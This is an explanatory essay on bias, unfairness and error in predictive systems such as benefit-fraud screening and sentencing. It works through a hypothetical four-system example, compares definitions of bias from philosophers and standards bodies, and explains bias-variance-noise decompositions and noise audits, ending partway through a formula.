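# Bias, unfairness and error in predictive systems: how they differ and what each requires of a measurement or a remedy

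## How a predictive system decides, and four ways it can go wrong

A predictive system is a statistical model together with the rule that turns the model's output into a decision about a person. Lenders use such systems to choose borrowers, courts consult them on bail and parole, and benefits agencies use them to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. Philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists have written extensively about when these decisions are unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, this literature began to grow rapidly in 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend.

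Much of the writing since then has compared how systems treat different groups. But a system can also be wrong about a person whose group fares no worse than any other, and it can leave a person's case to chance. These failings have different causes, and evidence of one may not reveal the others.

### From a score to a decision

Predictions in this sense can be about the past or present as well as the future. A model that estimates whether a claim already on file is fraudulent makes a prediction, because it infers something the agency cannot see from what it can. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, divides the process into stages. First, somebody reduces people to rows and columns of data. A training procedure then searches past cases for patterns that went with the outcome and summarizes them in a model. Finally,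 somebody applies the model to a new person and acts on the result.

For a yes-or-no question the model usually produces a risk score. The textbook's chapter on *Classification* gives the ideal version, which is the probability of the trait given everything on record about the person:

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here X is the recorded information, and Y is 1 if the person has the trait and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.7 means that 70% of people with records like this one have the trait. Many scores in use are much cruder. The chapter's example is the body mass index, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, which was not learned from data and overstates the risk for tall people.

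To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score at which the system starts to flag people. One way to choose it is to assign a number to the harm of each kind of mistake. Let c be the harm of stopping an honest person's payment and m the harm of missing a fraud. Flagging a person with score r has an expected harm of (1 − r)c, and leaving that person alone has an expected harm of rm. Flagging therefore does less expected harm when r > c / (c + m). The threshold is 1/2 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.8 if stopping an honest person's payment is four times as bad as missing a fraud.

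Capacity can determine the threshold instead. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) set one threshold to flag the riskiest 10% of hospital stays, as a health system with few places on a support programme might. They also explain how a threshold magnifies small differences. Suppose a change in how a computer rounds numbers shifts a person's score s by an amount δ. The decision can flip only if the original score was within that distance of the threshold t, that is, if |s − t| ≤ |δ|. A difference in the fourth decimal place can therefore stop a payment when the score is very close to the threshold.

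The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this type. New claimants of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment, and a model screens the requests for fraud. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official record of the system, lists the output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests that score above the threshold go to a member of staff for review, according to the magazine Counsel. That employee decides whether to pay without seeing the score or knowing that the model made the referral.

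### Counting the mistakes

A hypothetical agency with a harsher procedure screens 1,000 benefit claims for fraud and immediately suspends payment on every claim its system flags. Of the 1,000 claimants, 200 are fraudulent and 800 are honest. The system flags 240 claimants, of whom 160 are fraudulent and 80 are honest.

A false positive is a person whom the system flags although they lack the trait, here an honest claimant who loses a payment. A false negative is a person who has the trait and escapes the flag. The agency has 80 false positives and 40 false negatives, so it makes 120 errors. Three ratios put these counts in proportion:

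- The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who lack the trait: 80 of 800, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait: 160 of 240, or 67%.

The denominators are easy to confuse. The same 80 people are a tenth of the honest claimants and a third of the flagged ones. A minister could truthfully say that nine in ten honest claimants have no trouble, and a critic that one in three suspensions affects an honest person. Even specialists make this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged, but the standard definition, used in *Classification*, is a share of the people who lack the trait.

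Overall accuracy, the share of people a system classifies correctly, can mislead in another way. The agency's system is right about 880 claimants in 1,000. If the agency flagged nobody, it would still be right about 800, but it would catch no fraud.

Fraud is a convenient example because a claim either is or is not fraudulent when the agency decides, so flagging an honest person is clearly a mistake. Forecasts are harder to fault, as the encyclopedia points out. If seven in ten people with a score of 0.7 go on to reoffend, the score was accurate even though three did not. The fraud example is also simplified because it assumes that the truth about every claimant is known. A real agency cannot count the frauds it missed unless it checks people it did not flag, which is why the DWP also sends its staff a random sample of low-risk requests.

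### Four systems for the same 1,000 claims

Suppose next that the claimants belong to two groups, A and B, each with 100 fraudulent and 400 honest people. The base rate of fraud is 20% in both, so it can't explain a difference in how often the groups are flagged. The agency can choose from four systems, each of which flags 240 people, though the noisy one does so only on average.

The skewed system catches 80 of the 100 fraudulent claimants in each group, but it wrongly flags 20 honest people in A and 60 in B.

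The fixed-error system also catches 80 in each group, and it wrongly flags 40 honest people in each. It flags the same honest people every time because they share a harmless trait that is equally common in A and B. For example, their bank account numbers might all end in 7, and by coincidence many of the frauds in the training data came from such accounts. The encyclopedia has a similar case, in which a bank's past records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who all defaulted. A model trained on those records may count the name against the next Jamila, even though she would have repaid.

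The noisy system flags people at random, with a 10% chance for each honest claimant and an 80% chance for each fraudulent one, regardless of group. The expected totals are the same as in the fixed-error system. This is a simplified version of noise, which in a real model mostly affects people whose scores are near the threshold.

In the lottery, the agency draws 240 of the 1,000 names at random, without using the files. On average, 48 of them belong to fraudulent claimants and 192 to honest ones.

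| System | Frauds caught (A / B) | Honest people flagged (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Precision | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 80 / 80 | 20 / 60 | 5% / 15% | 67% | 120 |
| Fixed-error | 80 / 80 | 40 / 40 | 10% / 10% | 67% | 120 |
| Noisy (expected) | 80 / 80 | 40 / 40 | 10% / 10% | 67% | 120 |
| Lottery (expected) | 24 / 24 | 96 / 96 | 24% / 24% | 20% | 344 |

The lottery's 344 errors are the 192 honest people it flags plus the 152 frauds it misses. That is worse than flagging nobody, which would produce 200 errors. Its precision equals the base rate, as it must when the draw takes no account of the evidence, and the other systems do 3.3 times as well. The advantage is realistic. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the British system, the department reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent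 requests as a stratified random sample. (The department's name for precision is the "true discovery rate".)

### What a group audit can and cannot detect

A regulator could audit the agency after one year and publish the number of honest claimants in each group who lost a payment. If the agency used the skewed system, the disparity would be obvious, with 20 in A and 60 in B. The regulator would find 40 in each group if the agency used the fixed-error system.

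If it uses the noisy system, the count in each group varies around 40 with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6. The most likely count is 40, but anything from 28 to 52 would be unremarkable. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap as wide as the skewed system's, which is nearly five standard deviations of the difference between the two groups. But the published figures cannot distinguish the noisy system from the fixed-error one. Even if the counts were 43 and 37, the regulator could not say whether the cause was chance or a fixed quirk slightly more common in A. An investigator who went through the 80 files might spot the account numbers, and a second run of the noisy system on the same claims would flag a largely different set of honest people, but comparing group totals involves neither step.

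*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this point with a diagram of two models. Each is equally accurate for both groups, but the two models make their mistakes about entirely different people. An auditor who compared accuracy by group would pass both, although the decision for anyone whom either model gets wrong depends on which model the agency happened to pick. In the worst case, which the paper constructs for a proof, nine models with the invented agency's error rate of 12% could each treat the groups equally well and yet disagree, between them, about every claimant. The mistakes of real models overlap far more.

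Zhang and Chu measured a mild version of the effect. They held a language model, its input records and the thresholds fixed, and changed only how coarsely the graphics chip rounded numbers before multiplying them. Out of 204,204 decisions, the coarser rounding changed 41 on one NVIDIA chip and 39 on another, and only about 22 of these decisions changed on both. No audit verdict changed under the unweighted tests they had chosen in advance. When they weighted the records to represent the population, however, one gap between the sexes, already at 0.04999, crossed the limit of 0.05. The share of decisions that changed was far smaller than the noisy system's 10%, but the rounding on the chip determined the outcome in those cases, and the main audit did not detect this.

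The opposite confusion is also possible. Priest (2026) argues in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* that audits which look at only one decision per case can mistake instability for a disparity between groups. Stability also doesn't show that a system is sound. An auditor who ran the fixed-error system a hundred times would get the same list each time, with the same 80 honest people on it. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) warn more generally, in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, that several models may agree about a case and all be wrong.

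### What a wrongly flagged person might say

Under the skewed system, the 60 honest people flagged in B can complain that their group is treated worse, because an honest member of B is three times as likely to lose a payment as an honest member of A. The 20 honest people flagged in A don't have that complaint, but they can say the system was wrong about them, as can every honest person flagged by the fixed-error or noisy system. Honest people flagged by the noisy system can also complain that chance decided their case, because another honest claimant with the same chance of a flag kept the money.

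The philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative and non-comparative justice helps to sort these complaints. What a person is due sometimes depends on how others fare, and sometimes can be worked out without looking at anyone else. The complaint about the group is comparative, because the claimant objects to being treated worse than somebody relevantly alike. "You were wrong about me" is non-comparative, because the claimant appeals to what they were owed, and could make the same complaint if they were the only claimant in the country. The complaint about chance can take either form. The claimant may point to a neighbour with an identical file whom the agency paid, or may hold that a public body owes everyone a decision based on reasons, however it treats the neighbours.

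People drawn in the lottery can certainly say that chance decided their case. It is less clear that they can say "you were wrong about me", because the agency made no prediction about them. The lottery still stops the payments of 192 honest people in an average year, compared with 80 under each of the other systems.

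## What "bias" means, and why not all error is bias

An honest claimant who loses a payment may well call the agency's system biased, whichever of the four the agency chose. Whether the claimant is right depends on the definition of bias, which differs among statisticians, philosophers and standards bodies. Under some of their definitions, a system can be badly wrong about hundreds of people without being biased.

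### A random glitch and a faulty clock

One of the earliest definitions written with computers in mind comes from *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by the information scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. They call a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. They consider discrimination unfair if the system denies people something good, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Their main example is an automated credit adviser. It is biased if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, but not if it turns down people who persistently fail to pay their bills, because a lender has good reason to avoid them.

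Friedman and Nissenbaum then describe two cases that each meet only one of the conditions. In one, a random glitch alters the record of a single applicant, who happens to have an ethnic surname, and the credit adviser lowers the applicant's rating. They accept that the applicant has suffered unfair discrimination but deny that the adviser is biased, because a repeat of the glitch would be no more likely to affect people with ethnic surnames than anyone else.

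In the other case, from the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missile batteries tried to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles. The software used the battery's internal clock to predict where a Scud would be, and a small rounding error in the time grew for as long as the battery stayed switched on. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, which put the prediction off by more than half a kilometre. Friedman and Nissenbaum trace the deaths of at least 28 Americans in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to this fault. The fault was systematic, but they don't count it as bias because it involved no unfairness.

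The glitch case suggests that we can tell whether an error is systematic by asking whether the same people would be most likely to be affected if it happened again. The example is slightly too simple, though, because everyone in it is equally exposed. If an older computer handled group B's files and made glitches three times as common in them as in group A's, each glitch would still be random, but glitches would systematically affect group B more often. An error can therefore be pure bad luck for the person it affects and also be part of a bias against that person's group.

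The Patriot verdict is easier to question. Soldiers who relied on a battery that had been running for 100 hours were less safe than soldiers who relied on one that had just restarted, and the running time was no reason to protect them less. That looks like a systematic difference on inappropriate grounds. Perhaps the best reply is that the battery was meant to hit every Scud and got worse at it the longer it ran, but was not dividing protection among people. The benefits agency can't give this reply, because its system decides who gets paid.

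### Placing the four screening systems

The two conditions give a table with four cells. Only the top left cell is bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

| | Unfair | Not unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic | Credit adviser that marks down ethnic surnames; skewed system; fixed-error system (disputed) | Patriot clock error |
| Not systematic | Random glitch in a credit record; noisy system (disputed) | Lottery (disputed) |

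The skewed system is the easiest to classify because the two groups' honesty doesn't explain why it wrongly flags three times as many people in B as in A.

The fixed-error system wrongly flags the same people every time because of their account numbers. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition covers discrimination against individuals as well as groups, so the system seems to meet both conditions, even though it treats A and B alike. But someone who thinks discrimination is unfair only when it disadvantages a socially recognised group, such as a race or a sex, would move this system to the right, next to the Patriot.

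The noisy system resembles the random glitch, which Friedman and Nissenbaum call unfair. Their definition of unfairness makes that verdict awkward because it requires unreasonable grounds, and it is hard to say what the grounds of a random event are. In the glitch case, they could answer that the adviser relied on a false record. The noisy system involves no false record, so a critic could say that the people it wrongly flags are unlucky, like people whose post goes missing.

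The lottery gives everyone the same chance, but an honest claimant might still find it unfair that the agency ignored the evidence it had. The placement also assumes that the draw is random. Friedman and Nissenbaum mention a computer that is supposed to choose at random who receives a scarce drug but favours people near the end of the database because its random-number generator is flawed. A benefits lottery with the same flaw would belong in the top left cell.

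### Statistical bias, group difference and moral fault

Friedman and Nissenbaum use "bias" to mean a kind of moral wrong. Statisticians use it to mean how much an estimate is too high or too low on average over many repetitions. Bathroom scales that always read a kilogram too heavy are biased in the statistical sense, but calling them biased is not a moral judgement.

A system at the invented agency can be biased in one sense but not the other. Suppose the press office uses the share of claimants flagged as an estimate of the fraud rate, which is 20% in each group. The fixed-error system flags 120 of the 500 people in each group, or 24%, so the estimate is four percentage points too high for both. The noisy system and the lottery give the same figures on average. All three are statistically biased as measures of fraud, but none of them favours a group. The skewed system flags 140 people in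 B, or 28%, and 100 in A, or 20%. Its estimate for A has no statistical bias, because the 20 honest people it flags there are offset by the 20 people it misses who committed fraud.

People also use "bias" for a difference between groups, but a difference doesn't by itself establish a fault. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, cite American figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, both far from their share of the population. A critic who calls either figure morally wrong needs a view about what the distribution ought to be, and probably some facts about how it came about. Danks and London add that a shortfall of women may be more suspicious, given the history of discrimination against women at work, but they don't treat it as proof.

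They propose a neutral definition, in which bias is deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, and a model can meet one while failing another. A statistically biased model can be morally better than an unbiased one. Their example is a model that helps to allocate healthcare. Its predictions will influence who is healthy in future, so a model that reproduces today's pattern of health may help to preserve an injustice. Its developers could deliberately train it on data that reflect the pattern they think ought to exist, so that it deviates from the statistical facts to meet a moral standard.

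Leaving out information can have a similar effect. Suppose 25% of claims from people who had recently been in hospital were fraudulent, compared with 20% overall, and the agency kept hospital stays out of its model because nobody should be suspected for having been ill. If nothing else in the files revealed the stays, the model would put these claimants' risk at about 20%, which is five percentage points too low on average. Many people would think this error made the model fairer, though the agency would miss some frauds or scrutinize everyone else more. The example also clarifies Friedman and Nissenbaum's phrase "unreasonable or inappropriate" by showing that the ground for a decision can be informative and still be inappropriate.

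### Which norm does an accusation assume?

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Public Discourse, 2023). The word "systematic" makes this stricter in one respect than Danks and London's definition, because it excludes a single random glitch. Danks and London mention only deviation, so their wording would count such a glitch as bias, although their examples are all of lasting tendencies.

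Kelly also distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from an innocuous one. In the example given by *Bias*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calling a referee biased is a criticism because the referee departs from a norm of impartiality, while calling a coin biased only means that it departs systematically from the standard set by fair coins. The Patriot's clock error would count as bias in the innocuous sense, though philosophers disagree about whether that sense exists. Kelly relies on it to defend the account against apparent counterexamples and to reply to scepticism about the external world. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that it succeeds in neither case.

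That dispute makes little difference to someone assessing a complaint about a predictive system. Using Kelly's account, they can ask the accuser which norm the system has departed from. If the norm is that honest people in A and B should run the same risk of losing a payment, the skewed system is biased and the fixed-error system isn't. If the norm is that only evidence of fraud should count against a claimant, the fixed-error system is biased too. A campaigner might instead argue that the state should not screen people on benefits more closely than people who file tax returns. By that norm, all four systems are biased, including the lottery, and no adjustment to the model would help.

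A disagreement about whether a system is biased can seem to be about facts when it is about values. Danks and London describe a self-driving car that has to distribute risk between its passengers and people outside. If it gives priority to its passengers, people who think all lives should count equally will call it biased and people who think a car may favour its passengers will not, even if they all agree on exactly how the car behaves.

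The noisy system is a harder test for Kelly's account. Every year it violates the norm that like cases should get like decisions. If any dependable tendency to break a norm counted as bias, noise would be a form of bias. To distinguish the two, "systematic" has to mean that the errors either push an estimate the same way or fall on the same people. By that definition, the noisy system is biased as a measure of the fraud rate, which it overstates by four points, but it isn't biased against any of the honest claimants relative to the others.

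The norm may apply to the process or to the outcome, and Public Discourse points out that one can meet it when the other does not. A sample drawn from one city comes from a biased process, but it might happen to match the whole country. Conversely, the agency's noisy system is unbiased, but in some years it might wrongly flag 34 people in A and 46 in B. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in one direction or the other, about one year in six. A critic could reasonably object to that year's outcome but would be wrong to say that the system was biased against B.

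Some philosophers reject the appeal to norms and define bias by its function, which is to get from inconclusive evidence to a definite answer. On that view every predictive system is biased, even a good one, because the files alone never determine the answer. This may be a sensible way to think about minds and learning, but it is little help to the claimant, who wants to know whether something has gone wrong.

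### What ISO/IEC and NIST count as bias

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly define bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others, as quoted in *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023). The definition doesn't mention error, harm or unfairness. If the agency posted its letters to A on Mondays and to B on Tuesdays, that would be bias even if nothing depended on the day. A perfect detector that flagged all 200 frauds and nobody else would also be biased, because it would systematically treat fraudulent claims differently from honest ones.

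ISO/IEC accept this consequence in the introduction to their technical report on bias in AI (ISO/IEC, 2021). A passage quoted by the law firm Michalsons explains that a system needs some bias to meet its objectives. It calls this "desired bias" and contrasts it with "unwanted bias", which the objectives do not intend. The word "unwanted" also appears in the title of a later specification, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (ISO/IEC, 2024).

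The adjective alone therefore has to separate wrongful bias from acceptable bias, and the wording doesn't seem strong enough for that. If an agency set out to discourage members of B from claiming, the resulting difference would be one of its objectives, so on a literal reading the bias would be "desired". The drafters can hardly have meant that, and Smith notes that the 2021 report discusses unwanted bias in the context of fairness. But Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition classifies this case correctly without relying on context.

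The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from statistics. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, NIST's main publication on the subject, contrast bias, which distorts a result systematically, with random error, which balances out on average. In this context they call an AI system biased when it is systematically inaccurate. They consider that definition too narrow to cover all the risks, however, and sort bias into three categories:

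- Systemic bias is the tendency of institutions to favour some social groups and disadvantage others, with or without conscious prejudice.
- Statistical and computational bias often arises because the training data do not represent the people to whom the model will apply.
- Human bias consists of systematic errors in thinking, such as a preference for evidence that confirms what one already believes.

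Like ISO/IEC, NIST accepts that bias can be harmless or even useful. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of online shops whose software models customers' implicit biases to please them. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks published in January 2023, repeats that bias is "not always a negative phenomenon". It also states that reducing a system's harmful biases does not necessarily make the system fair, because some people with disabilities, for instance, may still be unable to use it. Version 1.0 is current, but NIST is revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

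The definitions give different verdicts on the same cases:

| Definition | Detector that flags only frauds | Letters posted on different days | Patriot clock error | One random glitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Not bias | Not bias | Not bias | Not bias |
| Kelly | Not bias | Not bias, unless a norm requires the same day | Bias, in the innocuous sense | Not bias |
| ISO/IEC | Bias, but desired | Bias | Arguable | Not bias |
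| NIST | Not bias | Not bias | Bias | Not bias |

Only ISO/IEC's definition covers every harmless difference in treatment. The letters would not qualify under NIST's categories, because nobody gains or loses by the difference and no estimate is wrong. A harmless distortion, such as an estimate that is always slightly too high, would qualify under NIST's categories. The Patriot qualifies under ISO/IEC's definition only if firing less accurately after 100 hours amounts to treating some objects differently from others, which is arguable. The random glitch is not bias under any of the four definitions.

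### Is a wide or a narrow definition better?

Schwartz and colleagues favour a wide definition of bias because, they argue, most attempts to deal with it concentrate on datasets and algorithms and overlook the habits of the people and institutions around them. NIST illustrated this as an iceberg with technical biases above the waterline and human and systemic biases below it.

Their best example comes from American disability law. A hiring test can "screen out" an applicant who does badly on it because of a disability and so loses the chance of a job. Comparing average results can miss this, because a test that is impossible for one disabled applicant may be easy for another. Closing the gap between the averages wouldn't necessarily help the person who cannot take the test. The example shows that a search for bias shouldn't stop at comparisons between groups. It is weaker as an argument against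 Friedman and Nissenbaum, because their definition already covers individuals, and the applicant would fail the test every time, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the job.

A better argument for a wide definition is that it lets people report a problem before deciding whether it is unfair. An analyst who finds that the agency wrongly flags 15% of honest people in B and 5% in A can record a bias immediately under Kelly's or ISO/IEC's definition. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's, the analyst must first establish that the grounds were unreasonable. That could take months, and the agency has a strong incentive to dispute the finding.

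Wide definitions of bias include too much. Schwartz and colleagues' chart of AI bias has about 50 entries, including groupthink, the sunk cost fallacy and uncertainty, and Smith counts 23 types of bias in the ISO/IEC report. An engineer told only to remove the bias from the agency's system would hardly know where to start. Danks and London conclude that merely calling an algorithm biased is "uninformative". The accuser also needs to specify which standard the algorithm deviates from, by how much, and whether the deviation is objectionable, all things considered.

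They also list five possible sources of the deviation: the training data, the choice of information, the processing, use outside the intended setting, and misreading of the output. The right repair depends on the source. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may drive well there and badly in the rest of the United States. Its owner could retrain it on data from more places or keep it in Pittsburgh. Developers can sometimes correct one bias by adding another, for instance by adjusting the processing to offset a known fault in the data.

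Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition is more useful to whoever has to repair the system. If a system is biased in their sense, its error will recur and has an improper ground that somebody can look for. In the fixed-error system that ground is the account number, which the agency can remove from the model. The noisy system has no such ground to remove, but the agency could run it many times on each claim and use the majority result, which would clear nearly every honest claimant. Repeated runs would not change the fixed-error system's results.

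Under a narrow definition of bias, an agency might conclude that other errors don't matter much, because complaints of bias get attention from courts and newspapers. American discrimination law, as Schwartz and colleagues summarise it, chiefly addresses people who fare worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. The applicant with the altered credit record fits neither description. That is a good reason to give such applicants another way to complain, but calling the glitch a bias would lead an investigator to look for a pattern that doesn't exist.

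It seems best to look for a wide range of differences between groups, but to be specific about what each one shows. "Group bias" can then mean a systematic difference in how a system treats members of different groups, or in how often it is wrong about them, whether or not the difference is unfair. The analyst can report the gap between 15% and 5% straight away, and the agency can't dismiss it by disputing the word "bias".

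## Dividing error into systematic error, variance and unpredictability

An analyst who finds that a system wrongly flags 15% of honest people in one group and 5% in another still doesn't know what to repair. The model may err in the same direction every time, it may have learned from too few cases, or the files may contain too little information to predict the outcome. Statisticians separate these causes by splitting the average squared error into parts, which is easiest to follow when a system estimates a number.

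### Splitting a squared error

Suppose the benefits agency also scores how much support disabled claimants need, and one claimant's true score is 60. The agency trains its model five times, each time on a different sample of past cases, and the five versions give this claimant 50, 54, 56, 58 and 62. The mean is 56, so the statistical bias is −4.

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. The distances are −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6, and their squares average 16, so the variance is 16. The errors measured from the true score are −10, −6, −4, −2 and 2, and their squares average 32, which equals the square of the bias (16) plus the variance (16).

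The two figures always add up in this way. Let t be the true score, y one model's estimate and m the mean of the estimates. Each error is the sum of two distances:

y − t = (y − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(y − t)² = (y − m)² + 2(y − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average over the five models. The first term on the right becomes the variance. The last term is the same for every model and is the bias squared. The middle term disappears, because the distances from a mean always add up to zero and (m − t) only multiplies them by a constant. So:

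mean squared error = bias² + variance

A third part appears when the outcome itself is uncertain. Suppose the agency is forecasting need a year ahead, and people with this claimant's file turn out to score 57 or 63 equally often. The best possible forecast is still 60, but it will miss by three points every time, which adds 9 to the mean squared error and brings it to 41:

mean squared error = bias² + variance + unpredictability

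Machine-learning papers usually call the last term "noise". In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, published in 2000, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos describes it as the unavoidable part of the loss, which arises with any learning algorithm. But it is unavoidable only given the information on file. If the people who score 63 are the ones waiting for surgery, the agency could remove it by recording who is on a waiting list.

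### Why yes-or-no decisions do not split so neatly

For yes-or-no decisions, Domingos defines the typical prediction as the one most of the retrained models give. Bias is 1 if that majority decision differs from the best possible one and 0 otherwise. Variance is the share of models that disagree with the majority.

Suppose the agency supports everyone who scores at least 55. The claimant qualifies, and three of the five models correctly predict this. The majority prediction is therefore right, and the variance of 2/5 is also the chance of a wrong refusal. If the agency raises the threshold to 57, the claimant still qualifies, but only the models that gave 58 and 62 predict it. The majority prediction is now wrong, and the variance, still 2/5, is the claimant's only chance of getting the support. If every model had given the mean score of 56, the claimant would certainly be refused.

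Variance adds errors where the typical decision is right and removes them where it is wrong. Without unpredictability, the chance of an error is B + (1 − 2B)V, where V is the variance and the bias B is 0 if the typical decision is right and 1 if it is wrong. Domingos thinks this helps to explain why unstable methods, such as decision trees, can do well even with little data. Unpredictability can also make a wrong decision turn out right. If 30% of people with a certain file are fraudulent, the best decision is to flag none of them, but a model that wrongly flags them all will still be right in 30% of cases.

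If we assume that a perfect model could determine the truth from each file and that the skewed system flags the same people every time, the formula separates the agency's four screening systems as follows.

| System | Errors from bias | Errors added by variance | Errors removed by variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed-error | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Noisy (expected) | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
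| Lottery (expected) | 200 | 192 | 48 | 344 |

The lottery gives everybody a 24% chance of a flag, so its typical decision is not to flag, which would be wrong about all 200 frauds. The randomness catches 48 of them but also flags 192 honest people. The noisy system overstates the fraud rate by four percentage points, yet it has no bias in this table, because the table concerns the typical decision about each claimant and the fraud rate is an estimate for all of them together.

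### A noise audit of federal judges

Human decisions vary too, often by more than managers expect. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the word for unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, which corresponds to variance and not to unpredictability. They measure it with a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same case independently. At one insurance company, most executives guessed that two underwriters pricing the same risk would differ by 10% or less. The median difference was 55%. The auditors could measure this difference without knowing the right price, but they would have needed the right price to tell whether the underwriters' prices were too high or too low on average.

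The most detailed audit in the book is much older. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports interviews with American federal judges in the autumn of 1979. The interviewers gave the judges seven facts about each of 16 hypothetical bank robberies and frauds, including the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, and the judges said what sentence the offender should serve.

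The analysis covers 208 judges, whose average prison term was seven years. *Noise* gives the standard deviation of the sentences for a single case as 3.4 years, which means that two judges picked at random would differ by 3.8 years on average. The standard deviation may be higher, because the sums of squares in the 1981 paper imply about 4.3 years.

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of noise:

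- Level noise is variation in how severe judges are on average.
- Pattern noise is disagreement about which cases deserve more severity. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes an earlier study in which some judges were fairly lenient with drug traffickers and harsher with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse.
- Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case, for example because of mood or tiredness.

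The book's illustration shows how the first two combine. One judge's average sentence is five years, two years below the overall average. The average sentence for a certain case is 3.7 years, so if general leniency were all that mattered, this judge would give 1.7. The judge actually gives four years, which is a level error of −2 and a pattern error of +2.3. Across all the judges and cases, the squares add up as they did for bias and variance:

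system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Clancy and colleagues attribute 45% of the variance in prison terms to the cases, 21% to the judges' general severity and 34% to interactions between judge and case. The 34% includes 23% that the 1981 paper traces to disagreements between judges about how much particular facts should count. Kahneman and colleagues describe level noise (the differences in general severity) and pattern noise as about equal, apparently because they count only that 23% as pattern noise. If the other 11% is also disagreement between judges, pattern noise was clearly larger. Some of the 11% may be occasion noise, which the audit couldn't isolate because each judge saw each case only once.

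### What a fixed model removes, and what comes back

A fixed model has one level of severity and one way of weighing the facts, so the result no longer depends on which official handles the case. It also has no occasion noise if the computer repeats the calculation exactly, although Zhang and Chu's rounding experiment showed that exact repetition can fail close to a threshold.

The model's own pattern of error remains, however. If one of 20 officials in an office distrusts account numbers ending in 7, this adds pattern noise that affects about one in 20 of the claimants with such numbers. If a model has the same quirk, it affects all of them every time, and the error now counts as bias.

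Strict rules for human judges have a similar effect. According to *Noise*, the expected difference in sentence length between American federal judges fell from 17% in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93, after mandatory sentencing guidelines took effect. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and the gap between a relatively harsh judge and an average one, which had been 2.8 months, then doubled. Many judges had objected that the mandatory guidelines stopped them from properly considering the details of a case. If they were right, the guidelines reduced variance partly by adding bias.

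Noise returns when the agency changes or reruns its model. A retrained model, like a new official, may be stricter with everyone, which is level noise, or weigh the facts differently, which is pattern noise. A language model that chooses its words partly at random can give two different answers about the same file. If staff review the cases that a model flags, their own noise also affects the final decision.

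### Errors that cancel out between groups

A model's mean error across everyone can be small even when its mean error for each group is large. Suppose need depends on income and heating costs, but the agency's model uses only income. Groups A and B are the same size and have similar incomes, but B's members live in colder homes, which adds eight points to their need on average. The model overestimates A's need by an average of four points and underestimates B's by four, so its mean error overall is zero.

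Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021), in *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, prove that a linear regression that lacks a relevant variable will generally predict too high on average for one group and too low for the other. The standard fitting method makes the overall mean error zero, so if one group's errors are positive on average, the other's must be negative. When the groups are the same size, their average errors are also equal in size. The gap disappears only in special cases, such as when the groups have the same average on every variable.

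In the simulations, a linear model with both relevant variables had mean errors of about 0.001 in each group. Without one of the variables, the errors were −1.01 and +1.01. A random forest, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, still had errors of about 0.49 in opposite directions without it. The simulated data were accurate and representative, so neither prejudice in the records nor a shortage of people from one group caused the errors.

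This kind of gap doesn't show up in squared errors, because four points too high and four points too low both contribute 16. The model would seem to serve A and B equally well, although only B's members lose support. To find the gap, an auditor has to compare the groups' average signed errors.

### Matching the repair to the cause

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into the three parts and subtract one group's from the other's:

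gap = |(B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) + (N₀ − N₁)|

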